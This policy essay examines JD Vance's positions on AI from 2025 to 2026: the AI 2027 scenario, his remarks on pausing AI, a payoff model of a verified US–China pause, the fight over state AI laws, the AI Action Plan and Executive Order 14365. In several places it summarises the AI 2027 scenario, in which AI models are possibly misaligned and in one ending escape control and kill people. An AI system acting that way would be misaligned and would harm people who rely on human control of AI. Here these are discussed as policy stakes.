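OpenBrain tells the president in the story early on how capable its models are. He knows much less about whether they are safe, and when he asks, the company says it has tested them thoroughly and that they obey. By the time the safety team's doubts reach the government, the evidence is still ambiguous and every week of delay would reduce America's lead. American diplomats start to think about an arms control treaty only in August 2027, when most of their colleagues would rather increase that lead.

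If AI 2027 is right about how such a crisis would unfold, a White House would have to prepare well in advance. It would need to protect the weights of advanced models before China stole them, and it would need experts outside the companies who could examine the models. It would also have to work out with China how each country could check on the other, which negotiators could hardly do in a few weeks. Vance had promised in Paris to protect AI from theft, but he had said nothing about outside experts or about checks between the two countries.

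AI 2027 also complicates Vance's complaint that established companies use safety rules against competitors. In July 2027 of the scenario, the companies that have fallen behind ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because OpenBrain has the president's support. The test Vance proposed in Paris would make an official suspicious of those companies, even though the regulation might have helped. The slowdown ending gives him better grounds for worry, because OpenBrain becomes safe partly by absorbing its rivals, and a small committee of executives and officials ends up controlling half the world's AI computing power.

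### How the authors revised their forecast

In a November 2025 note, the authors explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, not the date by which they expected all this to happen, as many readers had assumed. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland said on AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the overall timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He said they had tried to be as plausible as they could at that level of detail, though each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole.

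They also corrected parts of the forecast behind the story. One important milestone in the forecast is the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at an AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. In July 2025 they reported that changes to the forecast had made the median for this milestone a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In December they replaced a graph because they had generated the original curve incorrectly, and added that Lifland's own median at publication had been 2030.

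These changes to the dates are substantial, but they matter less for the question Douthat put to Vance, since a government would face much the same decision in 2030 as in 2027, with more time to prepare. AI 2027 had said from the start that its forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and that the changes it described for 2027 might happen up to about five times faster or slower. But when Vance read it that spring, before any of these notes, it placed the crisis in the third year of his own term.

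### The interview in Rome

Vance and Douthat spoke at the American embassy in Rome the day after Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass. The New York Times published their conversation, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, on 21 May 2025. They spend most of an hour on immigration, tariffs and Catholicism, and discuss AI only near the end.

Two of Vance's earlier remarks are relevant here. He said his faith made him less devoted to the free market than some on the right wanted, because he saw the market as a tool and thought politics should help citizens live a good life, with dignified work. Later he complained that American regulation was "incredibly rewarding to software" and punished people who make physical things. He credited this contrast between "bits" and "atoms" to Peter Thiel and the economist Tyler Cowen, acknowledging Thiel's influence on his view of regulation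 more directly than he had in Paris. The complaint also fits awkwardly with his Paris warning about overregulation, since he was now saying that regulation already favored software. He could reply that AI also depends on physical things, such as power stations and chip factories.

Douthat then noted that the new pope had taken his name from Leo XIII, who developed a Catholic response to industrialisation. Douthat called Vance a "point person" for the administration on AI and asked whether an economic revolution was likely while Trump was in office and how much Vance worried about the downsides.

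Vance began with jobs, about which he was optimistic. He repeated his example of the cash machine, but now said that there were more bank *tellers* than when it arrived, where before he had said only that there were more customer service staff. He again gave no figures. He expected something similar for truck drivers. Instead of staring at a highway for 13 hours a day, they might do more of the last stretch of a delivery, sleep better and earn more. When Douthat called this a forecast of fairly slow change, Vance agreed. He therefore can't have accepted the timetable of *AI 2027*, at least for the economy, since in that story a cheap AI model outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee by July 2027.

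Vance said his real worry was "pretty much everything non-economic", starting with companionship. Young Americans were dating less, he said, and so were not marrying or starting families. He blamed dating apps in part, and thought technology had made it harder for young men and women to talk to each other. He said AI could make this "profoundly dark and negative", because millions of teenagers might form relationships with chatbots that did not have their best interests at heart. In his view, a chatbot can give its user a constant "dopamine rush" and has no needs of its own, so real people, who do have needs, become disappointing by comparison. He said he had discussed the subject with the pope that day.

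At the 2024 hearing, Vance had described a predator misusing a chatbot. His new worry was a chatbot that does harm while working exactly as a company might want, by keeping a teenager talking for as long as possible. An open model or a smaller competitor would not solve that problem, because a startup also profits from users who cannot stop. Vance did not say whether the government should act.

Vance also said that people might soon wake up in a world without cybersecurity, where the idea of a safe bank account was a relic, and that AI might interfere with communications in space. He then said that he was worried about "this stuff" and had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest, Kokotajlo, though he had not listened to the podcast. He did not describe the paper's scenario or say which parts of it he believed.

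Douthat's last question on AI was whether the government was capable of taking a pause. He meant a case where AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way, not the "ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He also raised the arms race himself. Vance replied, "I don't know". He asked whether the People's Republic of China (PRC) would carry on if America paused, leaving everyone "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

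Vance said no more about a pause and turned to the Church. He said the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership", at least not on a full scale, through all the changes that AI would bring. He thought the Church was, and said he prayed that Pope Leo would recognise both the challenge and the opportunity. Leo took up the subject in an encyclical in 2026.

This division of labour has some merit. A church may well be better than a government department at persuading lonely teenagers, or their parents, that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a friend. But the pope has no power to inspect Chinese data centres, and Douthat had asked what the American state could do in an emergency. Vance was also not offering to follow the Church's instructions. Earlier in the interview, discussing migration, he had said that a Catholic vice president should let the Church's teaching inform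 his judgement but still had to decide for himself.

### Did he say he was open to a pause?

Vance said he did not know whether the government could pause, and gave the possibility that China would not pause as a reason for doubt. He did not say what America would do if China stopped, and he never mentioned an agreement. The common summary of the exchange, that he was open to pausing if America's rivals agreed, therefore goes beyond what he said.

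Douthat asked about a situation in which AI already seemed to be slipping out of control, so a yes would not have meant that Vance supported slowing down in 2025. He also asked what the government was capable of, and Vance could have thought it capable of a pause without wanting one. A fair summary is that Vance was unsure whether the United States could pause even in an emergency, because China might not.

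### The race argument

Vance's reason for doubt was the race argument, which he had made in March without applying it to a pause. Supporters of this argument hold that the most capable AI will bring so much military and economic power that a country without it cannot defend itself. They also believe that China is close enough to overtake the United States during a pause, and that it would either refuse to pause or only pretend to. They conclude that America should not slow down alone, because Chinese domination would be worse than the dangers of going ahead.

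Officials in *AI 2027* fear that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless in a cyberwar, and they worry about nuclear deterrence. A reader who finds the scenario plausible has more reason to fear coming second than one who expects AI to resemble earlier software.

AI 2027 gives less support to the idea that a pause would be fatal. DeepCent is only two months behind when the committee votes, but China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power and American companies have 70%. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain falls back level with DeepCent, then pulls ahead again within a few months thanks to the American lead in computing power. The scenario is fiction and may be wrong about how fast an opponent could catch up, but anyone who cites it as a warning about Chinese AI should also consider its account of American advantages.

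China's behaviour in AI 2027 is also the opposite of what Vance feared. In the race ending, its leader offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, partly because he is losing and partly because his own experts have frightened him about misalignment. OpenBrain's managers ask the American president why he should stop when he is winning, and he rejects the offer. In the slowdown ending, China again wants both countries to slow down. But the Chinese reason about America much as Vance reasoned about China. DeepCent will not slow down alone because it would fall further behind, even though its developers suspect that their own model is misaligned.

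Vance's version of the argument is weakest where it compares Chinese domination with the dangers of going ahead. He feared AI that served Beijing, but in the race ending of AI 2027 no government controls the AI, and people die regardless of which country was ahead. Being first is valuable only if the winner can control what it has built. Someone who thinks such control is likely can reasonably worry more about China, but has to give a reason for thinking so, and Vance gave none.

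Even if every step of the race argument is correct, it shows only that America should not pause alone. It is not a reason to reject a pause that both countries keep, or a safety test that takes a week. The argument also makes security more urgent. In AI 2027, DeepCent relies on a model it stole, so an American company that races ahead without guarding its weights also speeds up its opponent.

Later advocates of a slowdown started from the same competitive pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in July 2026 employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to make a slowdown possible, and conceded that no company could slow down alone. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) reject the objection closest to Vance's, that the United States could not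 make sure China was slowing down too. Their title implies that the remaining obstacle is political.

### An example with two countries

A small example shows how much depends on that objection. The numbers are imaginary, and this is an illustration, not Vance's own reasoning.

Suppose that the United States and China each choose to pause or to race, and that each scores the result from 0 to 10. If both pause, each gets 8, because they have time to make AI safe. If both race, each gets 3, because they run a high risk of losing control of AI. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 10.

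If the United States and China cannot check on each other, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China pauses, the United States gets 8 by pausing and 10 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by pausing and 3 by racing. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 3, although both would have preferred the 8 they would get if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline.

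Inspectors might catch a country that races during a pause early enough for the other country to start racing again, which would leave both with 3. If they do so with probability *p*, cheating brings an average of 10(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, or 10 − 7*p*. That is less than the 8 for keeping the pause whenever *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%. Inspections also raise the honest country's average payoff from 0 to 3*p* when the other cheats.

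| What the countries do | US score without inspectors | US score if inspectors catch half of all cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 8 | 8 |
| US races, China pauses | 10 | 6.5 |
| US pauses, China races | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |

In the right-hand column, pausing is better if China pauses, by 8 to 6.5, and racing is better if China races, by 3 to 1.5. The inspectors alone have made pausing the best response to a pause, without either country becoming kinder or more frightened of AI.

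The United States would still have to guess whether China would pause. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to a Chinese pause. With inspectors who catch half of all cheating, pausing is worth 8*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 6.5*q* + 3(1 − *q*), so pausing is better once *q* is above 50%. If the inspectors catch 90% of cheating, the threshold falls to about 7%. Good verification makes cheating less tempting and reduces the trust a country needs to risk a pause.

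Fear of the technology can have a similar effect. If the risk of losing control of its own AI lowers the lone racer's score from 10 to 6, a country does better to pause than to race when the other country pauses, even without inspectors. But the United States would have to be more than 60% sure that China would pause. For governments that think they could win safely, the choice to pause therefore depends on verification, which is still useful to other governments.

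The real situation is more complicated because the two countries are not equal and would choose more than once. It is also uncertain how high *p* could be. American diplomats in *AI 2027* reason that large data centres are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point. But some of OpenBrain's most valuable secrets are ideas simple enough for one person to tell another. Inspectors would probably be better at counting chips than at finding out what researchers had learned. In the slowdown ending, engineers think they have workable methods, but politicians on both sides do not trust them and don't want to be seen giving in, so nothing happens.

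### Two readings of his answer

Some people concerned about AI risk thought Vance's answer was a remarkable success for *AI 2027*. They argued that the US government had treated new technologies as contests with China for more than a decade, so the scenario had not introduced that attitude. But they thought it was new for a vice president to be asked about pausing AI and not dismiss the idea. In their view, he had raised a sensible difficulty, whether America could tell if China had stopped, and seemed to have some understanding of why people feared losing control.

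Others thought the scenario had backfired. It presented a choice between pausing and risking a loss to China, and they expected policymakers who saw the choice that way to always reject a pause. In their view, Vance had read a warning about uncontrollable AI and found in it another reason to race China.

Vance had already made the race argument on 18 March, before *AI 2027* came out, so he did not learn it there. This counts against the simplest version of the pessimistic reading. The pessimists have a stronger case about what he took from the scenario. His worst case in Rome was AI under Chinese control, which resembles the sword in the wrong hands that he had talked about in Paris. The phrase about AI getting out of control was Douthat's, and Vance neither repeated it nor disputed it. He said little to show that he had absorbed the scenario's central claim, that an AI might end up under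 nobody's control.

The optimists can point to how Vance answered. If he had believed that racing was best whatever China did, as in the left-hand column of the example, the natural reply would have been a simple no. Instead, he gave China's choice as his reason, which implied that it mattered. This is the best argument for the common summary, but it is an inference from one unprepared answer, and politicians often give the reason that sounds best. He was also speaking to a sympathetic Catholic interviewer just after meeting a pope who had made AI one of his themes, which may have encouraged him to sound more troubled than he would have in front of investors.

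On balance, the interview shows that Vance was willing to treat a pause as an open question, which he had not done in Paris. It doesn't show that he wanted one. He identified the right obstacle but didn't ask how America might find out whether China had paused, and he mentioned no one in the administration who was working on that question. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026.

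Kokotajlo told Lawfare in 2026 that people who expected to "muddle through" should read *AI 2027*, because muddling through might look like that. In July of that year his group published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, and Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced them as the people whose first essay Vance had read. They proposed slower research, more openness from the companies, and a wider spread of power among companies and countries. In the new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China make the deal that they fail to make in *AI 2027*, and each can verify that the other is keeping it.

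## The fight over state AI laws and the populist right, June 2025 to spring 2026

In May 2025, the month Vance spoke to Douthat in Rome, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped the states from regulating AI for ten years. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so state legislatures were producing most of the new American rules. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number of state AI laws at nearly 100, with nearly 1,000 more pending. The moratorium would have suspended these laws without replacing them with a federal one. Only Congress could do this, since a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

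The proposal also set Vance's "tribes" against each other. Large technology companies wanted it, while most Republican governors and several populists in Congress did not.

### How the moratorium would have worked

The House version would have barred states outright from passing new AI rules or enforcing existing ones. The ban was in a section of the bill that set aside $500 million over ten years to modernise government systems with AI, according to a *USA Today* report that the podcaster Theo Von later read out to Vance.

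Senate Republicans had to redesign the moratorium because they were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority as long as its provisions concern federal spending or revenue. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, published a text that tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet connections. To receive the money, a state would have had to agree not to regulate AI for ten years.

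Accounts differed on how much a state would lose by refusing the condition. Reason reported that it applied to $500 million of new BEAD money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said that a revised text still held $42 billion "hostage", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Her figure is right only if the condition also covered money that Congress had already promised. An even split of $500 million among 50 states would give each $10 million, which California could easily have turned down. Few governors could have refused an average share of $840 million from the $42 billion.

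Supporters argued that American firms needed relief from state rules to compete with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* reports that big technology companies had pushed for the ban.

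The incumbents' support for the moratorium was a reason for suspicion by the test Vance had proposed in Paris. The companies had a fair point about cost, since fifty sets of rules are harder on a startup than on Google, and the moratorium might have helped small firms too. But that is an argument for a single national standard, which the bill did not contain.

### Vance's answer to Theo Von

Vance discussed the moratorium on Von's podcast on 7 June 2025. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, published a transcript of the exchange in *Theo Von calls AI provision in GOP's One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). Von said the ban sounded "really sketchy". Vance said it was meant to keep California from imposing "a super progressive set of regulations", and he repeated his Paris complaint about pictures of a black George Washington. He then gave the argument against the ban,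 that if the federal government wasn't protecting artists, the states would be unable to protect them either.

Vance said he could "kind of go both ways" on the provision, though he usually had "a pretty strong view on most things". He did not want California to control AI, but he also agreed with Tennessee's two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Bill Hagerty, that AI companies should not steal the work of country musicians in Nashville. He doubted that the provision would survive.

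Vance's case for the moratorium was about political bias. It did not include China or the costs to startups, the reasons the measure's sponsors and the industry gave. He also described the measure too narrowly, because it would have bound Tennessee as much as California. But his objection was a good one, because it identified the bill's main defect, that it removed protections without replacing them.

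Vance's doubts probably hurt the moratorium. *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported them alongside an admission by Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible, that members had not "socialized" the idea in the party beforehand. Vance was the administration's best-known critic of AI regulation, and the moratorium was the largest attempt to stop it. He may have supported it more firmly in private, but he had declined to defend it in public.

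### The Senate vote

Blackburn became the central figure in the Senate. She objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted certain kinds of state law. The deal collapsed almost immediately, while senators were voting overnight on amendments to the bill.

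On the evening of 30 June, Blackburn joined Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, according to Nextgov's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

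The vote count exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. If only Tillis voted no, Cruz voted to strike his own proposal. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) explains that a handful of Republican dissenters were enough to defeat the moratorium, because the party's majority was slim and the Democrats were united. Once it was certain to fail, the other Republicans had little to gain by defending it. The vote showed that this moratorium could not pass, but not how many senators would accept preemption that came with a federal standard.

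The vote on the amendment was not tied, so Vance did not vote on it. Later that day he cast the tie-breaking vote to pass the bill, which no longer included the moratorium.

### The populist objections

Most of the opponents objected on the grounds of states' rights. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and a former press secretary to Trump, led a majority of Republican governors in a letter against the moratorium and credited Blackburn with "leading the charge". Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, wrote after the vote that "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now."

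At the 2024 hearing, Vance had made a similar case for learning from the states. He hinted at the best counterargument when he spoke to Von. Companies sell the same model everywhere, so they may build it to satisfy the strictest large state, and California's legislators then govern what people in Arkansas can use. This is a real problem with rules on how companies train models, but much less of one with a law against impersonating a local singer, which a company can obey without redesigning anything.

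Blackburn's main concern was children. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports that parents who had lost children also appealed to lawmakers to strike the provision. This objection should have weighed heavily with Vance, because the moratorium threatened to block state action on the kind of harm to children that he had been warning about since 2024. In his answer to Von, however, he named musicians as the people who needed protection.

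Republican dissenters also warned about deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people) and about jobs, according to The Markup. It isn't obvious how state AI laws would have saved many jobs, since privacy or transparency rules don't stop an employer from automating. The jobs argument makes more sense as a complaint about power. If a technology may put people out of work, they have reason to resent a law that bars their state legislators from responding for ten years.

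Greene's remark about humans being safe points to a broader fear that machines will replace people. In a 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, described the political form of this fear as a story in which "tech oligarchs" spend fortunes on data centres to build systems that take away people's work, and with it their dignity and prospects. He thought this story fitted existing resentments of coastal elites and of chief executives close to the administration, which made AI a useful symbol for populists in both parties.

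Vance had voiced much the same fear in his American Dynamism speech. But in Leicht's story, the villains are Vance's friends and former investors.

### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote, the administration published the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in January. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had worked at Andreessen Horowitz, produced it over six months, according to *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025). The 28-page plan makes more than 90 recommendations. Sacks signed the introduction with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, then also serving as national security adviser.

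Vance did not sign the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), but it quotes his claim in Paris that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology. It also bases the whole plan on the argument that AI is a race, comparing it to the space race and calling for American "dominance".

The plan consisted of instructions and suggestions to federal agencies, so it could not repeal any law. The White House wanted agencies to ask businesses which federal rules got in their way, and then revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The Federal Trade Commission was to review every investigation begun under Biden and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel past orders that burdened AI companies too much. Lina Khan, whom Vance had praised when he was a senator, had run those investigations.

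The White House retreated from the moratorium on state AI laws but still used federal money to discourage them. It said that AI-related federal money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI regulations, and told agencies to consider a state's "regulatory climate" when awarding such money. Agencies could limit an award if the state's rules might make the funding less effective. The White House also said that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that did not restrict innovation too much.

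This wording gave something to both sides of the party and left agencies to decide which laws were prudent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that liked much of the plan, warned in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* that the funding clause could alienate Republicans who valued state autonomy.

Under the plan, the government would use its buying power to get the unbiased AI that Vance had promised in Paris. Federal agencies would contract only with developers who ensured that their language models were "objective" and free of "top-down ideological bias". This was milder than a rule for the whole market, because companies could still sell biased models to other customers.

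Vance's earlier support for open models also became policy. The White House wrote that startups could use open models without depending on a supplier of closed ones, and that open models had "geostrategic value" because they might become global standards. It let developers decide whether to release a model's weights.

The White House repeated Vance's claim that AI would complement people's work and not replace it, but its recommendations were more cautious and allowed for the possibility that some workers would be displaced. They included retraining for people who lost jobs to AI, a research hub at the Labor Department to study the effects, and planning for a range of outcomes.

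### What the plan kept of safety policy

The AI Action Plan does not use the phrase "AI safety", as the law firm Steptoe notes in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. After Vance's Paris speech, the administration had also renamed the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of the substance of AI safety remained, mostly under the heading of national security.

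The White House conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. It therefore recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, saying that the armed forces cannot rely on systems they cannot predict. *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model. *Control* means keeping a system within limits even when it does not behave as intended, and *robustness* means resistance to inputs designed to make it fail. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team lacked proof that this kind of research could have provided.

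The plan's later chapters, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, discuss the dangers of AI in more depth than any of Vance's speeches had. The White House wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It wanted CAISI to evaluate frontier models for these risks "in partnership with" their developers. It also wanted agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, update their plans for responding to AI failures, and examine Chinese models for hidden weaknesses.

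The plan's firmest safety rule concerns companies that make DNA to order, because a malicious customer could try to order parts of a dangerous pathogen. The White House recommended that all institutions with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers. It asked for a way to enforce this and said that voluntary promises would not be enough.

That rule applies to laboratories and, indirectly, to DNA suppliers. The White House proposed nothing as strict for AI developers, who would need no licence and would not have to test a model before releasing it. CAISI would depend on their cooperation. "Deregulation" therefore accurately describes what the plan asked of AI companies, but it is misleading about the government's interest in the dangers, since officials wanted to learn more about them and pay for research. The Institute for Law & AI, a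 research group, was "particularly excited" about the parts on evaluation and interpretability. The plan does not say what the government would do if CAISI found a dangerous model and its developer wanted to release it anyway.

### Vance at the July summit

The administration presented the plan in Washington at an event called "Winning the AI Race". Its hosts were the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. Vance gave Sacks's fellow hosts an interview of about 25 minutes rather than a speech. All-In's *Winning the AI Race* includes a machine-made transcript of the interview.

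Asked about Paris, Vance said Trump had "really wanted" him to go, and that they had seen a chance to announce that America was done overregulating. He criticised the "safetyism" of the Biden administration and of many Europeans. He said AI had problems, but that people terrified of them would fail to embrace its potential and so get the worst of the problems without the benefits.

That could happen to a country that neglects AI while others build it, because cyberattacks and fake videos cross borders. But a rule that prevents a harm would not necessarily have that result. Vance then named consumer protection, data privacy and censorship by technology companies as problems. He did not mention weapons or AI that people cannot control, although the White House published a plan that day with a chapter on the national security risks of frontier models.

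He was calmer about China than he had been in Rome. He called China a useful benchmark, and said that if America regulated itself "to death" and China caught up, Americans should blame their own leaders. But he also thought that too much attention to the comparison could become "a little bit of a crutch" and distract the country from building. He said America should sell China many products, but not its very best technology. These remarks are consistent with the race argument, but his concern about distraction suggests that he did not fear enslavement to Chinese AI as an immediate prospect.

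One of the hosts, Jason Calacanis, raised the populists' question of who is responsible if self-driving cars and robots put people out of work. Vance answered that if robots were taking all the jobs, output per worker would be soaring, but it was flat. He concluded that America had too little productive technology and told the story of the cash machine for the third time that year.

The productivity figures are a fair reply to anyone who thought mass automation had already happened, but they don't show whether it will. Vance was also counting on automation to replace some foreign workers, a position many populists would find awkward. Earlier in the interview, he had called automation his favourite answer to farmers who said they needed immigrant labour.

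Vance was worried about a different cause of displacement. He said some large technology companies were laying off thousands of people while applying for visas to bring in workers from abroad. He did not want companies "to fire 9,000 American workers" and then claim they couldn't find any, as quoted in Fox Business' *JD Vance calls out Big Tech for firing Americans* (2025). He called that a "bullshit story". He was talking about Microsoft, but admitted he had only just learned of the matter and had not yet spoken to the company.

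This was the most populist moment of the interview, and it let Vance attack a technology giant in front of technologists without criticising the technology. He did not explain how he knew whether companies were replacing Americans with foreign workers or with software. The government can restrict visas to limit the first, but Vance's programme of more automation and fewer rules speeds up the second.

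Others at the event were even less worried. Another host, the investor David Friedberg, said that AI was "not destroying jobs" and that the media were ignoring "immense job creation". Sacks said the consequences of losing the race were "unthinkable". Even if Sacks was right, that did not answer the question Calacanis had put to Vance, which was why an American victory would benefit a worker who expects to lose his job either way.

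### The order of December 2025

Trump returned to the state laws on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025), Trump objected that some state rules were too burdensome, ideologically biased or bad for American leadership. He told several federal agencies to challenge them.

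Trump also ordered a review to find state laws that required ideological bias or forced companies to alter truthful answers. He restricted access to federal funding, including BEAD money, for states that did not comply with a proposed national framework, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In June, Cruz had asked Congress to make broadband money depend on a state's AI laws, but the Senate struck the proposal 99 to 1. Trump now pursued much the same condition without Congress. A state challenging the order in court could cite that vote, since the Constitution gives Congress control over federal spending.

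In the order, Trump also said he wanted to work with Congress on a single national standard that would override conflicting state laws. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework* (2025), the standard would include measures to protect children, respect copyright, prevent censorship and keep communities safe.

Nearly every item on the list addresses a concern raised by critics of the moratorium. Blackburn had worried about children, the Nashville musicians about their work, and Vance about Californian progressives. A law on these lines would also meet the objection Vance had raised with Von, because it would replace state protections with federal ones. But those protections depended on a law that Congress had not written, while agencies could start pressuring the states at once. If Congress did nothing, states would face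 the pressure without the federal protections, which was close to what the opponents had rejected in July.

| Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Federal money involved | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on passing or enforcing them | No condition on states | Passed the House |
| Senate text, June 2025 | Ten-year pause in states that took the money | Broadband grants | Struck by the Senate, 99–1 |
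| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No direct effect | AI-related grants, at agencies' discretion | Recommendation to agencies |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Challenges by federal agencies, and a request for a national standard | Broadband and other grants | Signed by Trump |

### Preemption and jobs in 2026

Republican leaders in the House still wanted a light national approach. Speaker Mike Johnson promised the fifth annual Hill and Valley Forum that Congress would "simplify and streamline where we can, regulate only where we must", according to *Speaker Johnson*, a press release from his office. That slogan does not settle the dispute within his party, because Blackburn could have said the same and meant that Congress must regulate AI to protect children.

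Leicht told ChinaTalk that many politicians in both parties were still avoiding the issue because they did not know which way opinion was moving or what to propose. He expected them to study the polls after the November 2026 midterms and conclude that they could not go through another election without acting. If he is right, the serious attempt at a national law will come in 2027.

He also thought that a very small rise in unemployment would be enough to change the politics. A rise of one percentage point might be a normal part of a shift to a richer economy, he said, but voters would not put up with years of it. AI agents were especially good at the routine tasks that companies give to junior office workers. Each company could save money by hiring fewer beginners and hoping that someone else would train them, but if every company did this, there would be too few experienced workers a few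 years later.

Vance's cash machine example does not address this worry, because a graduate whom nobody hires has no job in which to learn new tasks. The Action Plan's main remedy was retraining, which suits people whose skills are outdated better than people who never had the chance to learn any. Leicht tentatively preferred a subsidy for hiring young workers, along with changes to a tax system that favours spending on AI over spending on wages. He warned against protecting existing jobs so strictly that companies become afraid to hire, as he thought Germany had done.

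Leicht said some companies were already using AI as a convenient excuse for layoffs that had other causes. He also said that AI companies held the best data on whether AI was helping workers or replacing them, and that the government could not see most of it. In July 2025 the White House had told its statisticians to study the question with data they already collected. If Leicht is right, they were using the wrong data, and neither Vance's optimism about jobs nor the populists' alarm had yet been properly tested.

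## The Pope, Peter Thiel and Vance's remarks on AI, spring and summer 2026

By one account, a new AI model frightened Vance in April 2026. In May, Pope Leo XIV published a long letter about AI and asked governments to regulate it. Vance had looked to the pope for moral leadership on AI a year earlier. Peter Thiel, who had given Vance jobs and campaign money, had lectured in Rome that year on the Antichrist. Vance praised the pope's letter but did not commit to any of the pope's demands on AI companies.

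### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, built Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and held it back from the public because of security concerns. A model that finds software flaws can help both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them, so it matters who gets it first. According to *Does JD Vance Have to Choose Between Pope Leo and Peter Thiel?* (2026), a Politico Magazine article, Vance saw the model and then, on a call in April, reportedly admitted to a group of AI chief executives that he found it frightening and urged them to "work together" on a response.

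This is a secondhand account of a private call, and Vance's spokesperson declined to comment for the article. If the account is right, Vance took part in the government's response to Mythos, at least by speaking to the companies. In Rome in 2025, he had talked about a world without cybersecurity as something people might wake up to one day, but now he was reacting to a model that already existed.

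Vance had reason to suspect Anthropic under the test he had proposed in Paris, since the company wants AI regulation and gains a good deal of attention from a model too dangerous to release. Seeing the model apparently outweighed any such suspicion, which was sensible, because a demonstration is better evidence than a chief executive's testimony. But "work together" commits nobody to anything. The AI Action Plan already asked the government to test models in partnership with their developers, and Vance is not reported to have asked for more than cooperation.

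By then the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting the government in court. Yet in the week before the pope's letter came out, Trump nearly issued an executive order extending the government's potential authority over AI, which was roughly what Anthropic wanted. He changed his mind at the last moment after David Sacks and others raised concerns. Sacks had already left his White House post. Politico does not report what Vance advised.

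On 19 May, that same week, reporters asked Vance whether the government should require a review of new AI models. According to The Dialog's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026), he said Trump wanted to be "pro-innovation" and to win the AI race, for the sake of both the armed forces and the economy, but that the administration also wanted to protect people's data and privacy. He admitted that AI "does have some downsides". He thought the administration had found the right balance between safety and innovation and would have to keep working on it.

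Vance neither accepted nor rejected a mandatory review. He also did not mention hacking, though a month earlier he had reportedly told the companies that it frightened him. His tone still differed from the one he took in Paris, where he had set safety against building. He now described safety as part of a balance. But if that balance was already right, the government did not need a new rule.

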